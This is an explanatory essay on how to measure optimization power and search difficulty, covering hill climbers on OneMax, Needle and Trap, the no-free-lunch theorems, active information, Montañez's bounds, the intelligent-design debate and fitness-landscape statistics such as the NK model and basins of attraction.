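Before the shuffle, flipping one bit always changes the value by one. After a random shuffle, two neighbouring strings differ by 2.5 on average, just like any other two strings. The shuffle destroys the property that *Is perturbation an effective restart strategy?* (2019) calls "neighbours with similar fitness", which means that two neighbours are more likely to have similar values than two strings that aren't neighbours.

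*The Neighbours' Similar Fitness Property for Local Search* (2020) gives formulas for how much this helps a searcher. For each fitness value, the formulas compare the share of better solutions in the whole space with the share among the neighbours of solutions at that value. On 20-bit OneMax, only 0.6 per cent of all strings have more than 15 ones, compared with 11 per cent of the strings that neighbour some string with 15 ones. A climber at a string with 15 ones has better odds still, since 5 of its 20 possible flips are improvements. After a random shuffle, a neighbour is only about as likely to be better as any other string.

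The hill climber makes some progress on the shuffled problem at first, because about two strings in five are better than a typical starting string. But by a rough calculation, it usually gets stuck at a value of 14 or 15, which scores between 4 and 6 bits. By then it has evaluated only a few dozen different strings out of a million, so it has very little chance of having found the best one. Averaged over all possible shuffles, no searcher can find the best string with fewer evaluations than blind search without repeats. This is an example of a no-free-lunch theorem.

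Swapping just two values, rather than shuffling them all, is enough to make the climber fail almost every time. Suppose the string of 20 zeros now has a value of 20, the string of 20 ones has a value of 0, and the other 1,048,574 strings keep their values. The climber almost always stops at a string with 19 ones, because all of that string's neighbours have a value of 18 or 0. Its chance of finding the best string falls from certainty to 1 in 524,288, the same as on Trap. The swap doesn't change the number of strings at each value, so the score for each value stays the same.

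A different baseline wouldn't solve the problem either. Under a non-uniform baseline, shuffling the values can change the scores, since a high value may move from a probable string to an improbable one. But if the needle is the string of 20 ones, Needle and OneMax have the same best string, and any baseline gives that string the same probability on both problems. Finding it therefore scores the same on both, although only OneMax has a slope leading up to it.

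### How much of the difficulty belongs to the searcher

Yudkowsky replied to David that a space has a structure only relative to a way of searching it. Some of the figures above support him. The hill climber needs more than three times as many evaluations for LeadingOnes as for OneMax, but only because it picks bits at random. A searcher that flips the bits one by one from left to right, and undoes each flip that makes things worse, solves both problems in at most 21 evaluations.

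Trap is also hard for only some searchers. Someone who knows how Trap works but not where the best string is can run the hill climber until it gets stuck, then flip all 20 bits, and find the best string after about 60 evaluations.

Trap is no harder than OneMax for at least one general-purpose searcher. Weise, Wu and colleagues (2021) study searchers that don't prefer good solutions to bad ones in *Frequency Fitness Assignment*. These searchers count how often each value has come up, and keep a new string if its value has come up no more often than the current string's. They also record the best string so far, but don't use it to guide the search.

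Such a searcher moves away from familiar values, whether the new ones are higher or lower. Its behavior depends only on which strings share a value. Trap differs from OneMax only in giving OneMax's worst string a new value that no other string has, so the searcher behaves the same way on both problems. Weise and colleagues tested the idea on a simple evolutionary algorithm in an earlier paper, and 3,333 runs on Trap gave almost exactly the same results as runs on OneMax. They also found that the method slows algorithms down on problems those algorithms already solve well.

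Changing the values doesn't affect this searcher, but shuffling the strings does. The searcher gets from one end of OneMax to the other because strings with nearly the same number of ones are close together, and a random shuffle scatters them.

By contrast, knowing how Needle works doesn't help. A searcher needs at least about 524,000 evaluations on average if it learns about the problem only by evaluating candidates and has no reason to expect the needle in one place rather than another. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) applies this limit to hill climbers, evolutionary algorithms and ant colony methods (searchers modelled on the way ants lay trails). No choice of neighbourhood lowers it. So difficulty depends partly on how a searcher moves, as Yudkowsky said, but also on how much the searcher learns from evaluations about where to look next.

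### Ten million identical bits and a pleasant song

In 2008, a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power*, whom Yudkowsky addressed as Toby, raised the same issue with an example that doesn't involve a hill climber. He compared two tasks that each require outputting ten million bits. In the first, all the bits must be the same. In the second, the bits must make a nice-sounding song when played as an MP3 file.

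Only two of the 2¹⁰˒⁰⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ possible strings solve the first task, all zeros and all ones, so the score is 9,999,999 bits. Many more strings make a pleasant song, so the song scores lower. If 100,000 of a song's bits could take any values and the song stayed pleasant, those variations alone would lower the score by nearly 100,000 bits. Yet a few lines of code can print ten million identical bits, while a pleasant song takes much more work. Toby concluded that the roughness of the search space must be part of any meaningful definition, as David had argued.

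Toby repeated the question two days later under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a post in which Yudkowsky asked economists for better ways to measure intelligence. He added a travelling-salesman problem, in which the task is to find a short route through many cities, and supposed that only two strings encode an acceptable answer. If the strings are the same length as before and each is either acceptable or not, this problem differs from the one with identical bits only in which two strings are acceptable. The two problems must therefore have the same score.

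Yudkowsky replied that the identical bits look easy to Toby because his mind invented a short program that prints them, without noticeable effort. A mind that couldn't see the pattern might struggle over every bit, yet might find it very easy to sing MP3s. If the searcher could only try random strings on a black box, a tester whose workings it can't see, the identical bits would be the harder task.

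Another reader pointed out that this depends on what the black box returns. If it returns only "good" or "bad", Yudkowsky is right, because the task with fewer acceptable strings takes longer. If it returns how close a string is to being good, the identical bits become much easier to find than the song.

The reader gave no figures, but they are easy to work out. Suppose the box counts how many pairs of adjacent bits match. Flipping every bit after the first bit of a pair changes whether that pair matches and affects no other pair, so a searcher can fix the pairs one at a time and finish within ten million evaluations. If the box reports only "good" or "bad", blind search without repeats would have to try about a third of all 2¹⁰˒⁰⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ strings on average. The acceptable strings and the score for finding one are the same in both cases.

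A problem that a short program can describe may still be hard to search. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) gives needle problems as an example. A description of one on 20-bit strings only has to state that it is a needle problem and give the needle's position, which takes 20 bits plus a small fixed amount. A typical random assignment of "good" and "bad" to the same strings takes about a million bits to describe. But the needle's short description doesn't help a searcher that never sees it. Toby found the identical bits easy because he had read the task, whose wording reveals the answer. Carola Doerr makes the general point that any single known problem can be solved in one evaluation, since a searcher can be designed to begin with the right answer.

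Changing the baseline might capture Toby's intuition. The 2008 post notes that people aren't impressed by a solution that is obvious to them. They treat it as probable from the start, even if a chimpanzee would never find it.

A baseline that favours the output of short programs has a similar effect. If each bit of the program were chosen by a coin flip, and some 300-bit program printed ten million ones, that output would have a probability of at least 1 in 2³⁰⁰ and a score of at most 300 bits. A program that printed a pleasant song would have to contain a tune and a way of encoding it, so it would presumably be longer, and the song would score higher. This baseline puts Toby's two tasks in the order he expected, but it still gives OneMax and Needle the same score when they have the same best string.

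### Power and effort

A later comment under *Measuring Optimization Power* distinguishes power from effort. Power is what people observe when they look at a mind's effect on the world, regardless of how the mind searched for it. Effort is closer to what computer scientists study when they ask how many steps an algorithm takes, and it depends heavily on the searcher. The commenter says they confused the two for years.

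Distinguishing optimization power from effort makes Yudkowsky's measure consistent, since the score depends only on how improbable a result is without an optimizer. Measuring effort also requires specifying the searcher, the information it starts with, what it learns from each evaluation, and which of its resources count as effort. Changing any of these can change the effort enormously without changing the power.

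In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky accepts that "some search spaces are just easier to search than others", but the only absolute sense of "easy" he recognizes is how likely random selection is to succeed. Beyond that, he prefers to ask how easy it is to find an algorithm that searches the space well.

That question separates OneMax from Needle. Many simple algorithms find the best string quickly on OneMax, but an algorithm can do so on Needle only if it happens to try the right string early. But to measure this in bits, someone would have to list the possible algorithms and say how probable each one is without an optimizer. The result would depend on those choices, just as scores for outcomes depend on the list of outcomes and the baseline.

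Anyone who separates power from effort also concedes much of what David and Toby wanted to show, because the score then doesn't rank optimizers by their ability to search. A program that checks all 1,048,576 strings scores 20 bits on all four problems. The hill climber almost always scores 19 bits on Trap, so by this score the program that checks every string is the stronger optimizer.

The comparison changes greatly when each searcher may evaluate only 200 strings. The hill climber still almost always scores 20 bits on OneMax, while blind search averages about 7.5. On Trap, the climber still nearly always scores 19 bits, far more than blind search. Both comparisons use the same formula, but limiting the number of evaluations makes the scores reflect how well each searcher uses them.

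## What no-free-lunch theorems say about searching without structure

The hill climber beats blind search on OneMax because neighbouring strings have similar values. No-free-lunch theorems show that when a searcher can't count on any pattern in how the values are arranged, all searchers do equally well on average.

### The theorem and its conditions

The best-known version comes from Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. The search space is finite, and so is the set of possible values. A problem is a function *f* that gives each point in the space one of those values. A searcher picks a point, sees its value, and uses everything it has seen so far to pick the next point. It never evaluates the same point twice. After *m* evaluations it has seen a list *v* of *m* values. For any two searchers *a* and *b* and any list *v*,

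Σ P(*v* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*v* | *f*, *m*, *b*)

where both sums run over every possible function *f*. If all functions count equally, then, each list of values is as likely with one searcher as with the other. Any measure of performance that depends only on the list, such as the best value found, must also have the same average. Running time isn't such a measure, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

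Three points, A, B and C, are enough to check this by hand. If each has the value 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions. The first searcher always evaluates the points in the order A, B, C. The second starts at B, goes next to A if B's value is 1 or to C if it is 0, and then evaluates the remaining point.

| Values at A, B, C | Values the first searcher sees | Values the second searcher sees |
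|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 001 | 010 |
| 010 | 010 | 100 |
| 011 | 011 | 101 |
| 100 | 100 | 001 |
| 101 | 101 | 011 |
| 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 111 | 111 | 111 |

Each searcher gets each of the eight possible lists exactly once, though on different functions. Both find a 1 within two evaluations on six of the eight functions. The first fails on 000 and 001, and the second on 000 and 100.

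Anyone who knows a searcher's rule and the full list of values it found can work out which points it visited, and so recover the function. Two different functions therefore never produce the same list, so with eight functions and eight possible lists, each list must come up exactly once. The same argument works for any finite space. It also covers searchers that make random choices, since each of these is equivalent to choosing a deterministic searcher at random.

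Averaged over all functions, a searcher that always moves downhill is as good at finding high values as one that always moves up. Häggström explains this odd result in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems*. Choosing a function uniformly at random is the same as drawing the value of each point independently, so the values seen so far don't help predict the next one. He compares this to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled pack laid face down on a table, where no order of turning over the cards is better than any other.

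*No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that no-free-lunch theorems do not hold for functions on the real numbers, apart from a few extreme cases. But Wolpert and Macready point out that computers store numbers with finite precision, so a search on a computer always meets the theorems' requirement of finiteness.

Many real searchers break the rule against repeats, and *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that the equality then fails. Wolpert and Macready avoid this problem by counting only evaluations of new points. If repeats count, a searcher that makes them, as the hill climber did on Needle, can do worse than blind search without repeats, even averaged over all functions.

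### Classes closed under permutation

A no-free-lunch theorem can hold even when the average doesn't include every function. A class of functions is *closed under permutation* if shuffling any member's values among the points always gives a function in the class. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state a sharper theorem that Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001. If all functions in a class count equally, all searchers have the same average performance on every measure if and only if the class is closed under permutation.

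On the three points, the functions 100, 010 and 001 form a closed class. The first searcher finds the 1 after one, two and three evaluations, and the second after three, one and two, so both average two. Without 001, the class is no longer closed, and the first searcher averages 1.5 evaluations while the second still averages two. The first searcher does better without knowing anything about the class, because its fixed order happens to leave the third point until last, and neither remaining function has its 1 there.

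Igel and Toussaint also show that, for each value distribution, a closed class contains either all the arrangements of those values or none of them. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) applies this to a searcher that knows only the value distribution. The searcher knows how many of the remaining points have each value, but every arrangement of those values is still equally likely, so this knowledge doesn't help it choose where to look.

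### The score every searcher can expect

This fixes the average optimization power on a closed class. Suppose the space is large and no two points have the same value. After *m* evaluations, any searcher can expect the same score as the best of *m* random draws. The tail fraction of a single random draw is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The best of *m* draws has the smallest of *m* such fractions, and its average score works out at

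(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*) / ln 2 ≈ log₂ *m* + 0.8 bits

| Evaluations | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 bits |
| 10 | 4.2 bits |
| 200 | 8.5 bits |
| 1,000 | 10.8 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 20.8 bits |

The approximation is slightly low for very small *m*. For larger *m*, each doubling of the evaluations adds about one bit. Blind search on OneMax averaged only about 7.5 bits with 200 evaluations because many strings have the same score.

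Every searcher also takes the same time, on average, to reach a given level. Igel and Toussaint give this average as (*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1) evaluations, where *n* of the *N* points are good enough. For the 21 best of 1,048,576 strings, that is about 47,700 evaluations. So on a closed class, optimization power measures how hard a result is to find. A closed class that contains David's single hill also contains his mountain range, if the two have the same heights, and every other arrangement of those heights. His objection applies only when we know something about which of these arrangements we are facing.

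Wolpert and Macready also derive a benchmark that needs no assumption about where problems come from. They hold one problem fixed and count all possible searchers equally. The share of searchers that fail to reach a given level in *m* evaluations then equals the probability that *m* random draws without repeats would fail to reach it. In a large space without ties, half of all searchers score more than about 8.2 bits with 200 evaluations, so a searcher that scores less on some problem has done worse there than most others would.

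### How few classes are closed

For *N* points and *M* possible values, Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, show that the number of closed classes is

2ᴷ − 1, where *K* is the number of possible value distributions

A function that assigns 0 or 1 to each of eight points can have anywhere from zero to eight ones, so there are nine value distributions. A closed class contains either all the functions with a given distribution or none of them, which gives 2⁹ − 1 = 511 nonempty closed classes. There are 256 functions, so there are 2²⁵⁶ − 1 nonempty classes, or about 10⁷⁷. About 4 in 10⁷⁵ of these are closed.

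This count is weak evidence about real problems because it gives all 10⁷⁷ classes equal weight, and people don't choose classes of problems at random. Igel and Toussaint themselves ask whether the few closed classes might be the ones that matter in practice.

Their answer is more convincing than the count. Suppose the values in a class run from 0 to 20, but no move to a neighbour changes the value by more than 5. If the class were closed under shuffling, it would include a function with a 0 next to a 20, which breaks the limit. A limit on the number of local optima has a similar effect. Up to half of all 20-bit strings can be local optima, so a class that excludes functions this rugged isn't closed if shuffling its values could produce one. Limits like these are common because small changes to a design or a route usually have limited effects.

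A class that isn't closed guarantees only that some two searchers differ on some measure, and the difference can be tiny. Leaving one needle problem out of the class of all functions on 20-bit strings breaks the closure but has a negligible effect on the averages. Igel and Toussaint therefore say only that a "free appetizer" is possible. Even in a closed class, searchers can differ on average if the functions are weighted unequally.

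Wolpert and Macready also warn that knowing only that a class of problems has some structure doesn't justify choosing one searcher over another. The choice has to reflect what that structure is. They are right, but a searcher chosen without this justification can still succeed. On the class with 001 left out, the first of the two searchers did better, although nobody had chosen it because 001 was missing.

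### Dividing the bits between searcher and space

If a searcher does much better than blind search, it's natural to ask how many of its bits come from that advantage. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, propose a measure for this. Let *p* be the probability that blind search hits a target and *q* the probability that the searcher does. They call −log₂ *p* the endogenous information, −log₂ *q* the exogenous information, and the difference between them the *active information*:

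active information = log₂(*q*/*p*)

If the target is the set of outcomes at least as good as the one reached, and blind search gets a single draw, the endogenous information equals optimization power with a uniform baseline.

Their example is a lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. Eight different guesses out of 100,000 combinations have a probability of 0.00008 of opening it, which is 13.6 bits. Someone who knows that every digit is even has only 3,125 combinations to try, so eight guesses succeed with a probability of 0.00256, or 8.6 bits. The active information is the difference, 5 bits, or one for each wheel. False information can make it negative. Someone who wrongly believes all digits are odd will never open the lock, so the active information is minus infinity.

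Dembski and Marks also use the measure to compare repeated blind draws with a single draw. For a small target in a large space, 1,024 draws have about 10 bits of active information. But these draws use no knowledge of the problem, so the 10 bits come only from the number of draws. To separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of extra draws, we can give blind search the same number of evaluations as the searcher. The table below makes this comparison for the hill climber on the four 20-bit problems, with 200 evaluations each and the best string as the target.

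| Problem | Hill climber's chance of finding the best string | Active information |
|---|---|---|
| OneMax | Almost 1 | 12.4 bits |
| LeadingOnes | Slightly more than 1/2 | About 11.5 bits |
| Needle | Slightly less than blind search | Just below 0 |
| Trap | 1 in 524,288 | −6.6 bits |

Of the 20 bits for the best string on OneMax, any searcher that can make 200 evaluations gets 7.6 (log₂ 200) from the number of evaluations alone. The other 12.4 come from how well the hill climber suits the problem.

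The 12.4 bits come from the match between the climber and OneMax. We can't credit them to the climber alone, because it does worse than blind search on Trap, or to OneMax alone, because blind search gains nothing from its slope. Dembski and Marks describe active information as problem-specific knowledge that a programmer has built into the search. That is often true, and it fairly describes the person with the lock. But the formula only compares two probabilities, so it gives the same answer whether the match came from knowledge or luck.

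### Montañez's bound

*The Famine of Forte* (Montañez, 2016) limits how often a searcher can have a large advantage over blind search. It defines a problem as a target together with an "information resource", which is anything the searcher can consult, such as the values of the points. It pairs every target of one size with every possible resource up to some length and counts all the pairs equally. If blind search has a probability *p* of hitting the target on each query, a given searcher can have an average probability of *q* or more per query on at most a share *p*/*q* of the problems. The searcher can therefore have an advantage of *b* bits or more on at most a share 2⁻ᵇ of them.

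The proof is short when the target is a single point. If the resource stays fixed while the target varies, the searcher's probabilities, averaged over its queries, sum to 1 over all the points, so at most two points can have a probability of one half or more. In a space of 2²⁰ points, that is at most one target in 2¹⁹, and on those targets the searcher has an advantage of 19 bits.

The count in this proof includes problems in which the resource is misleading. Suppose the resource is the list of OneMax values. The target can be any of the 1,048,576 strings, but following the values upward leads to the string of 20 ones, which is the target in only one of these problems. Most optimization problems don't have this mismatch, because the target is by definition the set of points with high values.

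Montañez recognizes this and gives a second bound for cases in which the resource does depend on the target. A searcher's average chance of success per query is at most

(*I* + *D* + 1) / (−log₂ *p*)

Here *I* is the average number of bits the resource gives about the target, and *D* measures how far the target's distribution is from uniform. If a 20-bit target is equally likely to be any point, *D* is 0. If the resource gives the target's exact location half the time and is useless otherwise, *I* is 10 bits and the bound is 55 per cent. A searcher that uses the resource well succeeds just over half the time, so the bound is nearly achievable in this case.

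Montañez also claims that his first bound answers critics who doubt that real problems are uniformly distributed, because favourable problems are rare under any distribution. They are always a small share of the list, but they can still be probable. If every problem that a searcher meets is like OneMax, the searcher always has its advantage, however few such problems there are. Montañez writes that a net gain requires a distribution biased towards favourable problems, but his count doesn't show that such a bias is unlikely.

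He proves a matching result for search strategies, which bears on Yudkowsky's question of how easy it is to find an algorithm that searches a space well. A strategy here is any probability distribution over the points. For a fixed problem, at most a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of strategies have an advantage of *b* bits.

The actual share can be far below this ceiling. With a single target among 2²⁰ points, the ceiling for strategies that hit it at least half the time is 2⁻¹⁹. Under the uniform measure that Montañez uses, the exact share is about 2 to the power of minus one million, because a typical strategy spreads its probability thinly over nearly every point. If the list contained only strategies that each guess one fixed point, the share would be 2⁻²⁰. The answer to Yudkowsky's question therefore depends heavily on which searchers are on the list.

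### "Conservation of information" and intelligent design

Dembski and Marks call results of this kind "conservation of information." On their reading, a search can't create information about its target, so whatever makes it succeed must come from somewhere else. Their paper *The Search for a Search* treats choosing a good search as a search too, and measures the difficulty of that choice.

William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, is also a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that complex living things must be the work of an intelligent agent. His 2002 book *No Free Lunch* used the theorems against Darwin's theory. Häggström, a mathematical statistician, sets out the argument in steps:

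1. Blind search could never have found the DNA of a complex animal. Häggström accepts this, and puts the chance for a random sequence somewhere between 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and 1 in 10 to the power of a billion.
2. Averaged over all possible fitness functions, natural selection does no better than blind search.
3. If it has done better in fact, someone must have fitted the process to the landscape or the landscape to the process.

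Dembski still defends this approach. In *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins*, a 2026 episode of the podcast ID The Future, he applies a "law of conservation of information" to the origins of life.

The second step is a theorem, at least if we don't count repeated evaluations. Häggström objects to its assumption about biology, that nature drew the fitness function uniformly from all possible ones. If it had, changing one letter of a healthy person's DNA would be as bad as replacing the whole genome with a random one. Given how often human DNA mutates, none of us would be alive. Real fitness landscapes are clustered, meaning similar sequences tend to have similar fitness, as neighbouring strings do on OneMax.

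The biologist Allen Orr made a different objection to the argument, that the theorems don't apply when fitness changes over time. But Wolpert and Macready had also proved a version for changing functions, and Häggström finds Orr's objection unconvincing. Like the original, that version fails to describe evolution because it averages over landscapes unlike the real one.

The third step interprets a uniform draw as what we should expect from nature if nobody interferes. Dembski and Marks justify their uniform baseline with Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally likely when we know nothing that favours one over another. But the principle gives different answers for different descriptions of the same possibilities, as happened with the yearly and ten-year survival rates of machine parts. Häggström adds that uniform distributions are rarely good models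 of physical or biological systems. He explains clustering by the fact that similar causes tend to have similar effects, which needs no designer.

A uniform average over landscapes includes the clustered ones, but it is a poor way to express ignorance because it makes a very strong claim about the landscape, one that measurements of neighbouring sequences cannot change. Häggström illustrates this with a thought experiment in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2005), an earlier version of the paper. Suppose a biologist measures fitness at 1,000 pairs of neighbouring sequences, with the pairs far apart from one another. The two values in each pair are nearly equal, while values from different pairs usually differ a lot. A person who holds to the uniform average must still predict that the next pair of neighbours will be as unlike as any two sequences, however many such pairs turn up,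 while anyone else would conclude that the landscape is clustered.

Häggström doesn't claim that clustering is enough, since a clustered landscape can still have high peaks that natural selection can't reach. He says that anyone who argues that natural selection can't reach certain peaks has to study the real landscape or a realistic model of it.

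## Describing the terrain: neighbours, peaks and ruggedness

Studying the real landscape, as Häggström demands, requires a way to describe it. A complete description would list the value and neighbours of every outcome, so it would be far too long for all but the smallest spaces. Biologists and computer scientists therefore use summary statistics, such as the number of peaks. But two landscapes with the same statistic can differ enormously in how hard they are to search.

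### Neighbours come from the searcher's moves

The problem usually determines the outcomes in a landscape and their values, while the neighbourhood depends on what the searcher can do in one move.

Suppose a manager picks a team from four people with skill ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A team of exactly two is worth the sum of its ratings, and any other team is worth nothing. Of the 16 possible teams, counting the empty one, the best is the pair rated 3 and 4, so choosing it scores 4 bits.

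If the manager can only add or remove one person at a time, every pair is a local optimum, because its neighbours have one or three members and are worth nothing. If the manager can also swap a member for someone outside the team, every pair except the best has a better neighbour. For example, starting from the weakest pair, worth 3, swapping person 1 for person 3 raises the value to 5, and then swapping person 2 for person 4 raises it to 7. Allowing swaps therefore removes five local optima without changing any outcome, value or score.

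In his 1995 technical report *One Operator, One Landscape*, the computer scientist Terry Jones makes this dependence explicit by giving each operator its own landscape. An operator is a rule for producing new candidates from old ones. A genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and breeds new ones, has at least two operators: mutation, which alters one candidate, and crossover, which combines parts of two. On Jones's view, it therefore searches several landscapes, so there is no single answer to how rugged "the" landscape is. His dissertation, *Evolutionary Algorithms, Fitness Landscapes and Search* (1995), also makes the probability of each move part of the landscape.

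Jones distinguishes the structure of a landscape from navigation on it. Allowing swaps changes the structure of the manager's landscape, while navigation includes whether the manager takes the best available swap or the first one that helps.

### Peaks, walks and distances

The simplest statistic is the number of local optima. A 20-bit string is a local optimum when its value is higher than those of its 20 neighbours. If all strings have independent random values, each of these 21 strings is equally likely to have the highest, so the expected number of local optima is 2²⁰/21, or about 50,000, compared with one for OneMax.

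Another statistic comes from a random walk that flips one random bit at each step and accepts every result, good or bad. The *autocorrelation* compares the values *s* steps apart:

ρ(*s*) = Cov(*f*ₜ, *f*ₜ₊ₛ) / Var(*f*)

On OneMax, a 20-bit string with 15 ones is five above the average. The next flip removes a one with probability 3/4 and adds one with probability 1/4, so the expected excess falls from 5 to 4.5. The expected excess shrinks by a tenth at every step, which gives ρ(*s*) = 0.9ˢ. With random values, the correlation is zero after one step. The *correlation length*, which *Graph-based representations in modern protein science* lists among the standard measures of ruggedness, is how far the walk can go before the values become unrelated. By convention, this is the distance at which the correlation falls to about 0.37, which is nine to ten steps on OneMax.

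Jones's dissertation proposes a third statistic, *fitness-distance correlation*. If *d* is the number of moves from a string to the nearest best string, then

*r* = Cov(*f*, *d*) / (σ_*f* σ_*d*)

where each σ is a standard deviation. A value of −1 means that strings get steadily better towards the target, and a positive value means that they tend to get worse. Jones took the idea from artificial intelligence, where a search program works well if it has a good estimate of the distance left to its goal. He found the statistic a remarkably reliable guide to how hard many published test problems were for a genetic algorithm. It does require the location of the best string, so nobody can calculate it exactly for a problem that is still unsolved.

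The table gives all three statistics for the earlier 20-bit problems and for one new problem, Ridge. On Ridge, the value of most strings is their number of zeros, so the hill climber moves toward the string of 20 zeros. But a string made of a run of ones followed by all zeros has a value of 20 plus its number of ones. These strings form a narrow ridge that rises from the string of 20 zeros to the string of 20 ones, which has the highest value.

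| Problem | Local optima | Correlation after one step | Fitness-distance correlation | Hill climber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneMax | 1 | 0.90 | −1 | Succeeds after about 59 evaluations |
| LeadingOnes | 1 | 0.85 | −0.32 | Succeeds after about 200 |
| Ridge | 1 | 0.90 | Almost +1 | Succeeds after roughly 450 |
| Trap | 2 | 0.90 | Almost +1 | Almost always gets stuck |
| Needle | All but 20 strings | 0 | −0.004 | Needs about 1.1 million |
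| Random values | About 50,000 | 0 | About 0 | Almost always gets stuck |

The autocorrelation can't distinguish OneMax from the deceptive Trap, because the two differ in the value of a single string. The fitness-distance correlation separates those two but groups Ridge with Trap, because on both, fitness rises with distance from the target across nearly all strings. Ridge is still easy, because 21 strings out of a million form a path to the target that the climber is certain to find.

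The number of local optima does better on this list, but it depends on how one treats ties. Nearly every string on Needle is a local optimum if that means a string with no better neighbour. If a local optimum had to beat all its neighbours, Needle would have only one, the same as OneMax.

Statistics estimated from a sample can also miss changes that matter to a search. Swapping the values of two strings made the hill climber fail on OneMax, but a random sample of 10,000 strings has only about a 2 per cent chance of including either of them.

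### One parameter from a single hill to disorder

The NK model, which Stuart Kauffman and Edward Weinberger published in 1989, shows how ruggedness can arise. A string has *N* positions, and its value is the average of *N* contributions:

*F*(*x*) = (1/*N*) Σ *F*ᵢ(*x*)

The contribution *F*ᵢ depends on the setting at position *i* and on the settings at *K* other positions. The modeller draws a random number for each combination of these settings. With *K* = 2 and two possible settings per position, each position has a table of eight random numbers.

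When *K* is 0, each position has a best setting regardless of the others, so the landscape is a single hill. When *K* is *N* − 1, changing any position redraws every contribution, and neighbouring strings have unrelated values. In between, one change redraws *K* + 1 contributions on average, so for all but the smallest *K* the correlation between the values of neighbouring strings is close to 1 − (*K* + 1)/*N*. With 20 bits, the correlation falls from 0.9 at *K* = 0 to about 0.8 at *K* = 3, 0.5 at *K* = 9 and zero at *K* = 19.

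*On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes* (Li and Zhang, 2025) simulates climbs on NK landscapes with nine positions and four possible settings at each, like the four letters of DNA. At each step, the climber moved to a randomly chosen better neighbour. There was one peak at *K* = 0 and 27 at *K* = 1. At *K* = 8, where all values are random, the expected number of peaks is about 9,400. The share of climbs that ended on the highest 14 per cent of peaks fell from 100 per cent at *K* = 0 to 24.8 per cent at *K* = 8.

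Within this family, more rugged landscapes are generally harder to climb. But in their review of the theory, *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) argue that ruggedness alone is a poor guide to whether a climber can reach a peak. If *K* stays fixed while strings get longer, the probability that any accessible path, one on which every step goes uphill, connects two distant strings tends to zero. On a fully random landscape, which has far more peaks, such a path almost certainly exists between two strings once the gap between their ranks passes a threshold.

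When each position interacts with only a few others, a small group of positions can block every uphill path to the best string, whatever the other positions are set to. Suppose a 20-bit string consists of ten pairs, and each pair adds 2 to the value if it reads 11, 1 if it reads 00, and nothing otherwise. Changing a pair from 00 to 11 one bit at a time means passing through 01 or 10, which lowers the value. An uphill path to the best string therefore exists only from strings with no 00 pairs, which make up (3/4)¹⁰, or 5.6 per cent, of all strings.

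This landscape looks fairly smooth by two measures. It has 1,024 peaks, about a fiftieth as many as random values would produce, and the values of strings one step apart have a correlation of 0.82. But Srivastava and colleagues report that even on large random landscapes with four settings per position, an average peak can be reached by uphill paths from 52.8 per cent of all strings.

Biologists call the pattern in the pairs *reciprocal sign epistasis*, in which two changes each do harm alone but help together, or the reverse. Srivastava and colleagues review results showing that a landscape without ties that has *n* peaks must contain at least *n* − 1 cases of it. A landscape with none therefore has no false summits. But a landscape with many positions can have a single peak even if almost every pair of positions shows the pattern. Local measurements can therefore sometimes rule out false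 summits, but they can't determine how many there are.

### Basins and the chance of arriving

A *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points that lead to a given peak. The optimizer that Yudkowsky described to Legg has a small target with a large basin. But researchers use the term for two sets. The greedy basin contains every string from which a climber reaches the peak by always taking the steepest uphill step. The adaptive basin contains every string with at least one uphill path to the peak. Without ties, each string belongs to exactly one greedy basin but can belong to thousands of adaptive ones.

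*Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025), which presents a toolkit for landscape statistics, measures the accessibility of the best outcome by the share of the space in its basin. It treats a share near 1 as a sign that simple hill climbing can readily reach the best outcome from most starting points. This inference is safe for greedy basins if the climber is greedy, but not for adaptive basins, because a climber may not take the uphill path that leads to the best outcome.

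Each climb on a random landscape with 9,400 peaks ends on only one of them, so about one climb in 9,400 ends on the average peak, however large its adaptive basin is. Similarly, on the ten-pair landscape, 5.6 per cent of strings have an uphill path to the best one, but the hill climber reaches it from a random start only once in 1,024 attempts, because each pair is equally likely to settle at 00 or 11.

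Counting paths has the same weakness. Srivastava and colleagues describe simulations in which allowing more settings at each position created more uphill paths to the highest peak but made reaching it less likely. The added settings also opened paths to other peaks.

Calculating the basin for a particular climber avoids the confusion. Jones's dissertation does this with "reverse hillclimbing", which starts from a point and works back down to the places from which the climber could have reached it. The results accurately predict how long that climber will take to find the point. A climber that moves differently on the same landscape needs a new calculation.

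### One peak and a very long climb

A landscape can be hard to search even if its only peak is the global optimum. In the three-bit landscape below, each string differs from the next by one bit, and the values rise from left to right.

| String | 000 | 001 | 011 | 010 | 110 | 111 | 101 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The only peak is 100. Starting from 000, a climber that always takes the smallest available improvement visits every other string before reaching the peak, while one that always takes the largest goes straight there.

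The same construction works for any length. On 20 bits, the cautious climber can need 1,048,575 steps, while the steepest climber never needs more than 20. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez (2026), in *When Is Local Search Both Effective and Efficient?*, cite a landscape of this kind, the Klee-Minty cube, which has an uphill path of 2ⁿ − 1 steps on *n* bits. They distinguish effectiveness (whether a searcher finds a good solution) from efficiency (whether it finds one quickly).

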